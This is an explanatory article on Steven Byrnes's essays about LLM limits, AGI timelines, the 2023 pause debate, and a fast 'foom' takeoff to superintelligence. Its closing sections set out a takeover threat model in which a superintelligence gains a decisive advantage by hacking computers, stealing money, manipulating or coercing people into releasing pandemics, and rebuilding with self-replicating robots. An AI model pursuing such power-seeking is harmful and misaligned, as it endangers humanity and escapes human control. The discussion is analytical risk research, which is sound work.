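# Steven Byrnes's "AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective"

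## The 2023 post: why limits on language models would not make AI safe

*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that AI could still destroy humanity even if the technology behind today's chatbots never becomes capable of it. Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how the human brain learns and what a machine that learned the same way would be like. He started blogging about AI risk in his free time around 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2. He posted the essay, a series of questions and answers, on 27 April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before, and Byrnes was annoyed at how many people mistook doubts about chatbots for doubts about AI risk as a whole.

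A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that developers train first to predict text and then train further. Byrnes uses the term broadly, to include models that also handle images, models that use software tools, and models that have gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would radically change the world. Byrnes thinks it is obvious that TAI will come eventually. To anyone who doubts this, he replies that computer chips will one day be able to run brain-like algorithms that are as insightful as any human and think a hundred times faster, and that there could be trillions of copies with trillions of remotely operated robot bodies.

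In later writing, Byrnes uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) more often, meaning AI that can figure out unfamiliar things and complete large projects without human help. He expects it to be "brain-like AGI", a yet-to-be-invented AI that gets its abilities from the same algorithmic principles as the human brain but does not copy any particular person's brain.

### What a plateau-ist believes

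In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes sorts possible designs for transformative AI into six categories, A to F, which extend progressively further from large language models (LLMs). A and B are both LLMs, and A is the simplest case, the one people mean when they say that scale is all you need. C is a broad class of systems that resemble or involve LLMs. D covers systems that centrally involve deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. E adds neural networks that are not "deep" in that sense, and Byrnes puts the human brain here. F covers everything else.

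An LLM plateau-ist thinks that A and B, and usually C, will stop short of transformative AI. Byrnes also included a weaker version, in which LLM progress slows so much that some other design gets there first. Some people hold the view because they have a theory of what transformative AI requires and think LLMs have the wrong design for it. Others are unimpressed by current models and expect the world to run out of data or computing power before the models get good enough.

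Byrnes is in the theoretical camp. In a footnote he gave his own weights, without percentages and, as he said, without justification. He put little weight on A, B and C, and negligible weight on F. He was more nervous about C, because such a broad category must include possibilities he hadn't thought of. He thought E was the most likely, and suspected he might be the only full-time AI risk researcher who even considered it a possibility. The choice between D and E matters less than it may seem, because his safety research concerns systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan actions that will score well, and such a system could appear in C, D or E.

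One commenter found the line between LLMs and everything else too coarse. Saying that a bigger copy of the current model will never reach AGI is different from saying that no transformer (the network design behind current LLMs) will get there by training on text prediction. The second claim leaves open that the same network might get there with a different training objective. The commenter argued that these claims call for different interventions, which seems right, and the lettering only partly deals with this. In June 2026 Byrnes also conceded that the scheme was too old to specifically cover large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, which he by then regarded as part of what "LLM" means.

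Byrnes does not argue in the essay that plateau-ism is true. He wrote that doing so was outside its scope and hard for him to do in public because of information hazards. Spreading his ideas about what LLMs lack would be pointless if they are wrong and could bring transformative AI sooner if they are right. When questioned in the comments, he revealed one of these ideas, that reinforcement learning would have to play a much more central part than it did in the LLMs of the time. His argument is therefore only about what follows if plateau-ism is true. This is less of a weakness than it may seem, because the people he was trying to correct already believed in plateau-ism but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

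### From "not this AI" to "no danger"

Byrnes answered "A million times no" to the question of whether a plateau in LLMs would prove that worry about AI catastrophe is misguided. He gave two examples of writers who had confused the question of whether LLMs will plateau with the question of whether to worry about AI catastrophe.

Venkatesh Rao's blog post *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, about 7,000 words long, ends by Byrnes's account with the claim that a language model trained on internet data will not become a powerful agent, whereas an AI trained with a robot body might. Rao treats this as more or less enough to dismiss the worry about AI danger. Byrnes doubts that a literal robot body is necessary (he is somewhat open to a virtual one during training), but he grants the point for the sake of argument. If powerful AI needs robot bodies, he argues, people will sooner or later build AI with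 robot bodies. The discussion should then move on to whether those systems are dangerous, which Rao's post does not address.

In *Why I am not an AI doomer*, Sarah Constantin accepts that AGI is possible in principle, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making an AI value human life is technically difficult and perhaps impossible. She rejects only the claim that this will happen soon and through scaling LLMs, so Byrnes thought she should have picked a different title.

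This reasoning is hard to fault. Even if LLMs never become dangerous, another kind of AI might, and almost nothing written about AI risk before about 2022 assumed that the dangerous system would be a language model. But the argument only removes a reason for calm, and doesn't show that later AI will be dangerous. For that, Byrnes referred readers to the older literature and to his own introduction to the subject.

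Byrnes added that he would feel slightly *less* concerned if he believed A-type systems were sufficient for transformative AI. A commenter asked why, suggesting that if the algorithms outside C are unlike anything now familiar, they might turn out to be easy to control. Byrnes replied that he was comparing LLMs with AI in which reinforcement learning is central, not with something completely unknown. He thinks that more reinforcement learning generally makes a system less safe.

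A plateau would therefore allow more time to prepare, which Byrnes values because he thinks the world is extremely unready and safety research makes slow but steady progress. But the system that eventually arrived would be a kind he trusts less than an LLM. His "slightly less concerned" was a judgment "all things considered", so he thinks the danger of that system slightly outweighs the benefit of the extra time, though he does not explain how he weighed them. Someone who thinks twenty more years of safety research would help a great deal could accept the rest of the essay and still find a plateau somewhat reassuring.

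Byrnes also criticized safety researchers. He had noticed colleagues who, if asked, would put 50% or more of their credence outside C, yet who talked and planned as if all of it were in A to C, and often as if it were all in A. They may have focused on the LLM scenario because it is more urgent and easier to work on or, less charitably, their professed beliefs may have differed from their real ones. Two years later the gap looked wider to him. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the first of two essays that set out his full scenario, Byrnes (2025) guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance thought of LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

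### How long the reprieve would last

The argument would still be correct if the next kind of AI were a century away, but it would not be very urgent. Byrnes wrote in April 2023 that plateau-ists could feel good about 2023 and probably 2024, but should be increasingly uncertain after that. He thought ten or twenty years was more than enough time for techniques that were undeveloped or not yet invented to be developed and scaled up. He argued that nobody could be confident this would not happen by 2043, though he did not predict that it would.

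By June 2025 Byrnes was willing to give a range. In *Foom & Doom 1* he wrote "probably 5–25 years" and immediately added that nobody knows. He reminded readers who found this too short that it took five years to get from no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning as a whole was a backwater as recently as 2012. He told readers who found it too long that 2050 is not so far away, and that problems can resist a great deal of effort. In June 2026 he gave the same range, adding that it might be more than 25 years or less than five. A year of rapid progress in LLMs had not changed his estimate, which is consistent with his view that such progress does not bring what he is forecasting any closer. That view also means that little of what the leading laboratories publish could change his estimate.

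A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thought the whole range was unjustified, arguing that people have short timelines only because LLMs have succeeded. Without LLMs, the commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, and called this a big sigh of relief. The commenter pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if the brain has one, and argued that a machine that showed some intelligent behaviour before stalling would not mean anyone was one insight away from real intelligence.

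Another commenter answered by pointing to the falling price of computation. By a rough estimate, the human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second for thirty years. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. The commenter argued that if AGI becomes feasible around the time researchers can afford many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime, that time is now. The objector asked why a lifetime should be the yardstick when evolution had access to vastly more data. The commenter replied that they put some weight on both yardsticks, and estimated the chance of AGI in the next decade at around 20% if LLM progress fizzles. The objector was then no longer sure they disagreed.

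The cost argument is weaker than it first looks. Being able to afford an experiment lets more people try, but it does not tell them which algorithm to run. In October 2025 Byrnes disagreed with a writer who called it "extremely unlikely" that a new paradigm could go from conception to working AGI within seven years. Byrnes read this as a probability below 0.1% and said he would not have bothered to reply if the figure had been "below 20%". His argument needs a probability no higher than 20%. He also questioned the starting point, because the right idea may already be ten years old and obscure because it has not yet produced impressive results. The writer answered with longer precedents, such as the 41 years from backpropagation (the standard method for training neural networks) in 1970 to the image-recognition network AlexNet, which he dated to 2011. There are so few precedents that each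 side can pick one that supports its view.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, reached Byrnes's conclusion with a different argument. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepted for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm. He then applied Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. In its simplest mathematical form, the chance of waiting longer than a further *r* years is *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is one half when *r* = *a* and three quarters when *r* = *a*/3. Alexander's figures fit this formula. The transformer arrived in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so the median estimate for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance of seeing it within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years, with a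 25% chance within about five. He concluded that even someone who thinks AGI requires a shift as big as either should allow a 25% chance of that shift in the next three to five years.

The estimate depends heavily on which discovery the formula counts from. Byrnes's favoured category, E, lies outside deep learning. If the last advance of comparable depth was the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that Alexander places in 1967, the same formula gives a middle estimate of 59 years and a one-in-four chance within about twenty. Alexander regards the formula as giving an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will speed up the work. That may be right, but it is a separate argument that the formula does not support.

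The two writers also disagree about how the new paradigm would arrive. Alexander expects continuity. He thinks the big laboratories will not risk trying anything else while scaling LLMs still produces results. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from where LLMs left off and at the same rate. Extrapolating from LLMs would then work as a forecast even if LLMs themselves fall short. Byrnes expects a far sharper break, from a design that most people will have ignored until shortly beforehand.

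Byrnes thinks the exact date of AGI makes little practical difference. He wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that even if AGI were 25 years away, he would still be more likely to die from it than from all other causes combined. He also noted that people routinely plan that far ahead for retirement or climate change.

### Why he doubted the pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Byrnes wanted transformative AI to come later, but his view of the pause depended on what that AI would look like. He thought a pause on very large training runs was probably good if transformative AI would look like A or B, maybe good if it would look like C, and probably counterproductive if it would lie outside C.

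Limiting the scale of LLMs would slow progress toward transformative AI if LLMs lead to it. But if it requires a new algorithmic idea instead, GPT-4's scale or much less may be enough once someone has that idea. Byrnes guessed that scaling and algorithmic research compete for talent and money, so blocking scaling would shift both toward algorithmic research, which he fears more.

A commenter objected that language models help people write code and do research, so holding them back should also slow the search for new algorithms. Byrnes agreed that this was one consideration. He added that algorithmic progress might require many training runs at GPT-4's size or above, and that a pause might cut profits that companies would otherwise put into research. But he also thought that giant training runs might distract from algorithmic work, and that a pause would make it cheaper to reach the cutting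 edge, so more groups would compete there on cleverness alone. On balance he still thought, without great confidence, that a pause would speed up algorithmic progress. The commenter leaned the other way. He or she doubted that a pause would add much to the effort already going into algorithms, and worried that the gains from better tools would compound.

Most of this argument depends on how useful LLMs are as researchers. Byrnes put them in the same class as PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, and other everyday aids to productivity. If LLMs come to do a large share of the search for new algorithms, pausing them would directly slow that search, and his argument that a pause is counterproductive would mostly fail. He repeated the comparison in June 2026, saying that LLMs are and always will be worse than humans at the kind of research that produces a new paradigm.

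Byrnes also worried that people would remember a pause as an overreaction to nothing, which would make the next one harder to get, though he acknowledged that an early success might serve as practice. The commenter thought it was dangerous to base policy on a fear of crying wolf, and expected people to see a pause as a success if it produced visible safety research. Byrnes called it "incredibly stupid" that people get blamed for sensible precautions against things that turn out harmless, but he thought plans had to take that blame into account.

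Byrnes wanted less publishing instead of a pause. He asked AI researchers to keep ideas relevant to transformative AI out of public papers, code repositories and conferences, and asked their managers to stop tying pay, hiring and promotion to open publication. Companies in almost every other industry publish far less, and he gave SpaceX as an example. He did not expect this to delay transformative AI by much ("maybe a bit"), but he had no better idea. One of his footnotes suggests why researchers would find this hard. Many of them see the earlier arrival of transformative AI as a benefit, so he was asking them to give up credit to prevent something they want.

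Secrecy also helps only if the missing ideas are hard to find. One commenter observed that a huge number of people already work on algorithms, many of them long opposed to scaling. Byrnes replied that insights do not appear as soon as people look for them. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities across a network of connected facts, in 1982, and Byrnes asked why nobody had done so in 1962. Another commenter suggested that it had little use before computers. Byrnes answered that a 1960s mainframe could have run it, and that Gauss had the basic idea of the fast Fourier transform in 1805, though it is just as laborious to calculate by hand. The original question turned out to be why takeoff, the passage from AI of little consequence to superintelligence, should be fast. Byrnes apologised for misreading it and declined to answer because takeoff speed was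 off-topic for the post.

By 2025 Byrnes had grown more pessimistic about slowing AI down, partly because he expected the next paradigm to need too little hardware for governments to police. In *Foom & Doom 1* he also described a political problem. Campaigners against AGI talk mostly about LLMs, so the researchers he considers most dangerous, those trying to replace LLMs with something stronger, can reply that they dislike LLMs too. Many of these researchers already describe their work in safety terms such as "controllability" and "robustness", and he thinks they are mostly sincere. He understood why campaigners focused on LLMs. People had warned about future AGI since Alan Turing, but hardly anyone paid attention until the warnings were about a product people could see for themselves.

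### The word "plateau"

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note at the top of the essay saying that he basically stood by it, except for the word "plateau". Chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since Stockfish 18 (2026) crushes Stockfish 17 (2024), which crushes Stockfish 16 (2023), yet nobody expects a chess engine to take over the world. Byrnes wrote that he should have said in 2023 that LLMs might or might not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at certain others, and that those others matter so much that LLMs will never become transformative. One could still call this a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would stick at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. He blamed his original word choice on sloppy thinking and apologised for it.

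The correction makes the position easier to defend but harder to test. Someone who predicted a plateau in the ordinary sense would have to explain each new record an LLM sets. Under the revised wording, a record counts against Byrnes only if it is one of the "other things", which the note does not list. He has given examples elsewhere, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention. The revision also invites the objection that an AI might do enormous harm while still being bad at some of what humans do. In the 2023 comments, Byrnes admitted he had only thought of the possibility that LLMs could overpower humanity without being the best possible algorithm the month before. In June 2026 he was still betting against it, though he found it hard to be sure. He said then that he had never published his full case against LLMs and did not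 plan to.

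## Whether language models fall short and a stronger kind of AI remains to be found

Byrnes has not published his full case against LLMs, so readers have to piece it together from essays, comments and replies to critics. He argues that the human brain shows that some fairly compact algorithm can work out new things without outside help. LLMs, in his account, get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, and he thinks imitation cannot supply the kind of learning that lets people build a field of knowledge from nothing.

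### The brain as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls the thing that LLMs lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence that it exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and learns vision, language, movement and science. Another argument, which doesn't depend on the cortex being uniform, is that the instructions for growing the brain fit into a genome of about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people used this one brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets.

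Nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of contradictory theories about what its six layers do, and they come with only toy simulations. Byrnes takes this as a sign that a large discovery has yet to be made, because a correct and complete theory, run on a computer, would do what the cortex does.

The genome argument shows that a compact recipe for general intelligence exists, but not that LLMs lack one, because the code that trains an LLM is compact too. As with a person, nearly all of an LLM's bulk is in what it has learned. Byrnes therefore needs separate evidence that LLMs have the wrong recipe, and his usual example is that no AI can yet build a billion-dollar-a-year company unaided. If people were like current AIs, he writes, they could do narrow parts of running a business, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign the tasks and hold the project together. People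 manage without such help. They can also work out how to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without a research project to adapt the human brain to the job.

LLMs would fail this test in 2026 whether they lack an essential ingredient or are merely a few years short of passing. The test can distinguish between these cases only if LLMs keep failing it while they improve at everything else.

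People need far less practice than AI systems do, which is a more familiar sign of a missing ingredient. A teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours, while driverless-car companies train their systems on billions of miles. A long critique on LessWrong in June 2026 tried to explain away this gap. Its author argued that the teenager has already spent almost two decades seeing, moving and talking, so the thirty hours are only the last stage of a long training. In one experiment the author cited, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty when the experimenters disguised its objects. The author added that bigger networks need less data to reach a given level of performance, and that the brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps fifteen times the rumoured number of adjustable values in one of the largest LLMs.

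Byrnes replied that he had never meant to compare thirty hours with billions of miles. He was asking for a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of eighteen years on games, videos and books, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. He argued that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He added that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, although by his estimate vision makes up more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain. The critic agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gave about 60% odds that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program, with perhaps two years of varied driving experience, could match a human driver. The critique weakens the step from "LLMs need more data" to "the brain runs something radically better", but the two still disagree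 about how exotic the missing ideas are.

### Imitation and the odds of a proof

In the companion essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes thinks that when an LLM produces a step in a skilful plan, 99% of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, turns observation directly into behaviour. A model that sees a certain word come next learns to output that word. A person who watches a skateboarder, by contrast, learns what skateboarding looks like but takes it up only if they want to, and watching someone they despise may put them off.

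To support the 99% figure, Byrnes imagined asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof and guessed the chance of a correct answer after each stage of training. Feedback training rewards answers that human or AI raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a test or a proof checker. The last column below converts his guesses into bits, with one bit for each doubling of the chance.

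| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After feedback training | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

In Byrnes's example, which he called "somewhat-made-up", pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%, so the 99% figure does not follow from it. The difference matters little, because the total is so sensitive to the starting figure, which he chose freely. If the untrained model's chance were 10⁻²⁴⁸, the same later figures would give 99%. In a 2026 version of the example, Byrnes credited imitation with 322 bits and reinforcement learning with 10, or 97% and 3%.

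The calculation does show why developers cannot skip pretraining. A model that succeeds once in 10⁵⁰ attempts will never produce a correct answer for reinforcement learning to strengthen. But many of those 156 bits reflect the ability to write in sentences, so they are a poor measure of mathematical skill. The count also doesn't reflect how useful the model is to someone who wants a correct proof, which takes a thousand attempts on average at a 0.1% success rate, plus some way of recognising it, but only three or four at 30%. One commenter objected that the calculation gives the same weight to a bit recording which pastry a certain bakery is known for as to a bit that changes how the model reasons or what it aims at. Byrnes basically agreed, though he insisted that pretraining also shapes a model's goals. Counting where past gains came from also doesn't limit where future gains will come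 from.

Byrnes's other evidence relies less on invented numbers. In pretraining, a model learns something from every word, whereas in reinforcement learning a long attempt may yield only a pass or a fail. He estimated that even if half of all training computation went to RLVR, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. LLMs' written reasoning is also still mostly readable English. He would expect it to drift toward gibberish if reinforcement learning had changed the models deeply, because the reward usually depends on the answer and not on how readable the reasoning is. He also cited a 2025 experiment, though he wasn't sure how far to trust it, in which models without RLVR could generally solve the same problems as their RLVR-trained versions if they had up to about a thousand tries.

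A team at NVIDIA reported the opposite result. After prolonged reinforcement learning, its small model solved some problems on every attempt that the original model never solved. Byrnes replied that training could produce this result without teaching the model any new steps. Suppose a problem takes twenty correct steps in a row, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If training raises each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. That may well be what happened, but the reply concedes a lot, because much of what people call discovery consists of familiar steps in an order that nobody had managed to carry through before.

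In June 2026 another commenter told Byrnes that he was attacking a view hardly anyone holds, that plain text prediction will lead to AGI. The commenter said the default path is LLMs plus a huge variety of reinforcement learning environments, meaning simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and imagined their share of training computation growing from about 20% to 80% or 95%. Byrnes, whose definition of an LLM already covers all this, answered that it would still fall short, but gave no argument. He had himself cited AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and passed centuries of human theory in training runs of 72 hours, as proof that reinforcement learning can build a whole body of knowledge. He claimed only that nothing like this happens in LLMs today. In *Foom & Doom 2* he allowed that his rule of thumb might stop being true if RLVR grows enough.

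Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI will have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program that plans using a learned model of the game, than with LLMs. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubts that there is a sharp divide between the two. He replied under the essay that one can move gradually from LLMs to MuZero-like systems, for instance by using an LLM as a component of such a system. If so, LLMs could fall short in Byrnes's sense and still turn out to be most of the way to AGI.

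### Learning that lasts

Byrnes's strongest argument for a permanent limit on LLMs concerns continual learning, which is lasting learning from new experience while a system is in use. An LLM's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, stay fixed while people use it. Whatever it picks up during a task stays in its context window, the text it is processing. Byrnes complains that LLM researchers treat this as a problem of forgetting, which longer contexts or better notes would fix. He means a much larger change, like AlphaZero's over a million games or a person's over twenty years in a career, and no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what those twenty years would teach.

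Byrnes argues that an LLM could not, in practice, acquire this ability by imitating learners. He considers a transformer trained to predict each move of another program as that program learns a video game, from its first random moves to expert play. The other program improves by changing its own weights over millions of steps. The transformer's weights are fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run all those steps, which means running the algorithm rather than imitating it.

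Byrnes often illustrates the point with an experiment that nobody has run. An LLM would be trained on data with no trace of linear algebra, then given a shelf of textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the model would have to rebuild the whole chain of concepts in one pass through its layers for every token it produces. A person would spend weeks studying the books and come to understand them.

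A commenter argued that an LLM could learn from its own writing, because what it writes feeds back into its first layer. It could work out one concept, write an explanation suited to itself, and build on that. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations well. Byrnes replied that these notes would just be more textbook material. That seems too quick, since a good explanation reduces the number of steps a reader needs, which is why students learn calculus from modern books and not from Newton. How large the reduction could be is an empirical question, and another participant found Byrnes's side convincing, reasoning that squeezing years of successive changes into a few layers would probably be hopelessly inefficient. The first commenter also argued that automating AI research may not take anything as new as linear algebra, because existing ideas still leave so much to try.

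Even if Byrnes is right, an obvious way round the obstacle is to let a model work, collect what it produces, train it again on the best of that, and repeat. Byrnes accepts that this would be real continual learning, and explicitly left it out of his argument. Separately, he believes that no such loop will let LLMs invent and absorb useful new concepts. When a commenter pointed to a system that had just succeeded at mathematics in a similar way, Byrnes noted that it relied on a proof checker to identify correct work, whereas human mathematicians had never needed one. He then left the discussion with "Time will tell!" His claim of "never" depends heavily on his belief about such loops, for which he has given very little argument in public.

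### Whether LLMs could find the next paradigm

Byrnes's claim that LLMs will always be worse than people at inventing a new AI paradigm is easier to check, at least in part. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems and had each model propose experiments. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for every model, so that programming skill would not affect the score. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three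 months, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has not accelerated in the same way.

Byrnes's comparison of LLMs with PyTorch no longer holds, because LLMs now choose experiments, which PyTorch has never done. But choosing experiments is not the same as conceiving a paradigm, and Jaffe and Sherburn also examined originality. None of 540 final submissions by models contained a component that was new to the research literature. The models tuned known recipes, combined published parts, or occasionally altered one. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, which weakens this result as support for Byrnes. Of their submissions, 20% tuned known recipes, 72% combined published parts and 8% altered one.

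The problems also came ready-made, with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried roughly halved, though with so few problems that could be chance. They also list as a limitation that each run had only one graphics processor, far less than leading laboratories use. This hardly matters for Byrnes's purposes, since he expects the next paradigm to come from researchers playing with toy models. But the benchmark doesn't test the ability to decide which toy models are worth studying.

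OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in everyday work at the company in October 2026, its agents completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, pointed out that the agents were uneven, succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. This still looks like Byrnes's picture of workers who need angels, because people decide what to work on and the agents do pieces of a few hours each.

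Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT, from October 2026, fits that picture less well. 3-SAT is a logic problem that many computer scientists assumed would always take exponential time. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input. So an LLM discovered an important algorithm that people had missed, which is close to what Byrnes thinks LLMs will never do well. He could reply that a proof settles whether such a method works, while a promising idea about learning may look worse than its rivals for years. Feedback on ideas about learning is indeed slower and noisier, but that is no reason to expect LLMs to always be worse than people.

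### The Riemann hypothesis as an analogy

The most common objection to the idea that a stronger AI paradigm remains undiscovered is that someone would have found it by now. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes conceded that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years, but offered a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved despite a long-standing $1 million prize. His explanation was "I dunno! I guess it's hard." He added that the proof need not be complicated, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

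On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote in a post, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge said he had guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

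The analogy's basic point still holds. Able people failed to find a valuable result for 167 years, so the absence of a better learning algorithm today is weak evidence that none exists. The analogy's suggestion that the missing idea is simple has held up less well. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran past 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes his description of it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Someone may still find a short proof, but the only known one does not support the idea that what people have missed for so long must be simple.

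The analogy now also supports a conclusion that Byrnes did not intend. If the core of intelligence is hidden in the way the Riemann proof was, then it is the kind of thing that an LLM working with a person has already managed to find. Byrnes thought experts could quickly absorb the AI mathematics of earlier in 2026, such as the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, because it used concepts they already had, much as one learns a stranger's name. By contrast, a teenager who goes on to master advanced number theory has to change the way she thinks. Experts cannot yet absorb the Riemann proof at all, so nobody knows yet whether it contains new ideas or only an immense arrangement of old ones. Because Alpöge guided the work, Byrnes could also argue that a human supplied the direction.

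In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes wrote that he was not sure he even cared whether he was right about who would find the next paradigm, because his subject is the world after the discovery. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he added that if LLMs did become AGI, he would expect them to invent the more dangerous kind, unless they proved wiser and better at cooperating than people. His range of 5 to 25 years, however, assumes that research continues much as before, with LLMs as handy tools. If LLMs instead multiply the amount of research, the discovery becomes more likely to come at the early end of that range, or even sooner.

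## How quickly brain-like AGI would become superintelligence

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* he defends most of a scenario associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk. In this scenario, a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. This jump is nicknamed "foom". A superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. Byrnes says most of his colleagues now consider this scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

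### From obscurity to superintelligence

In Byrnes's scenario, brain-like AGI starts as an obscure line of research. He compares it to probabilistic programming today, which wins on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses and enthusiasts, but which most people ignore. It stays obscure because LLMs can already do so much, and a new method gets little attention or money until it does something they can't. Once it produces results that look impressive and on the way to AGI, such as real help with AI research, Byrnes guesses that superintelligence is only 0 to 30 person-years of research and development away. On his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years, at least 30,000 times as much work, in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which LLMs take over AI research.

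Byrnes estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to ASI would take between zero and two years. Zero would mean that a single training run passed both thresholds, perhaps in the same week. The system would still have to learn about unfamiliar subjects, but he pictures it as a million sped-up, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. They might know nothing about cryptocurrency at first, but after a day of reading and trying out code, which to them would be months or years, they would understand it better than any human expert.

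Byrnes doubts that the developers would release the system before it became superintelligent, or even use it much themselves. Training would be so cheap that nobody would need early revenue to pay for more chips, and engineers could work on a far better model instead of preparing the current one for customers. Some developers might also hesitate for safety or ethical reasons, and Byrnes thinks the case for consciousness will be much stronger for these systems than for LLMs. So the superintelligence would arrive in a world much like the present one, with better chips and cheaper LLMs that people take for granted.

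The superintelligence would then have a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to overpower or co-opt all its competitors. Byrnes explains this with the idea of "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken, such as chips that nobody has hacked or secured and people whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long argued for gradual takeoff, hopes that well-behaved AIs will use up these opportunities before a dangerous one can. Byrnes objects that a more capable system finds opportunities that a weaker one misses, so five years of mediocre AGIs all over the world would still leave plenty for a superintelligence to exploit. He thinks adding intermediate stages would not help, because at least one of them would still be a big enough jump to overpower everything before it.

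That last step depends on how large the jumps are, and Byrnes says only that he finds it implausible that progress would be gradual enough to avoid the problem. His conclusion about a decisive advantage therefore follows mostly from his prediction of a fast takeoff, and someone who rejects that prediction has little reason to accept the conclusion.

A commenter thought logistics would slow down even a superintelligence, because its chips and robots depend on a working industrial economy. Byrnes replied that it could steal money, hack most of the world's computers, and get people to release pandemics by hiring, tricking or threatening them. He said that to rebuild afterwards, it would need only a solar-powered chip and a robot that could make more robots. The commenter later agreed that an AI independent of the electricity grid could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

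### Why so little work would remain

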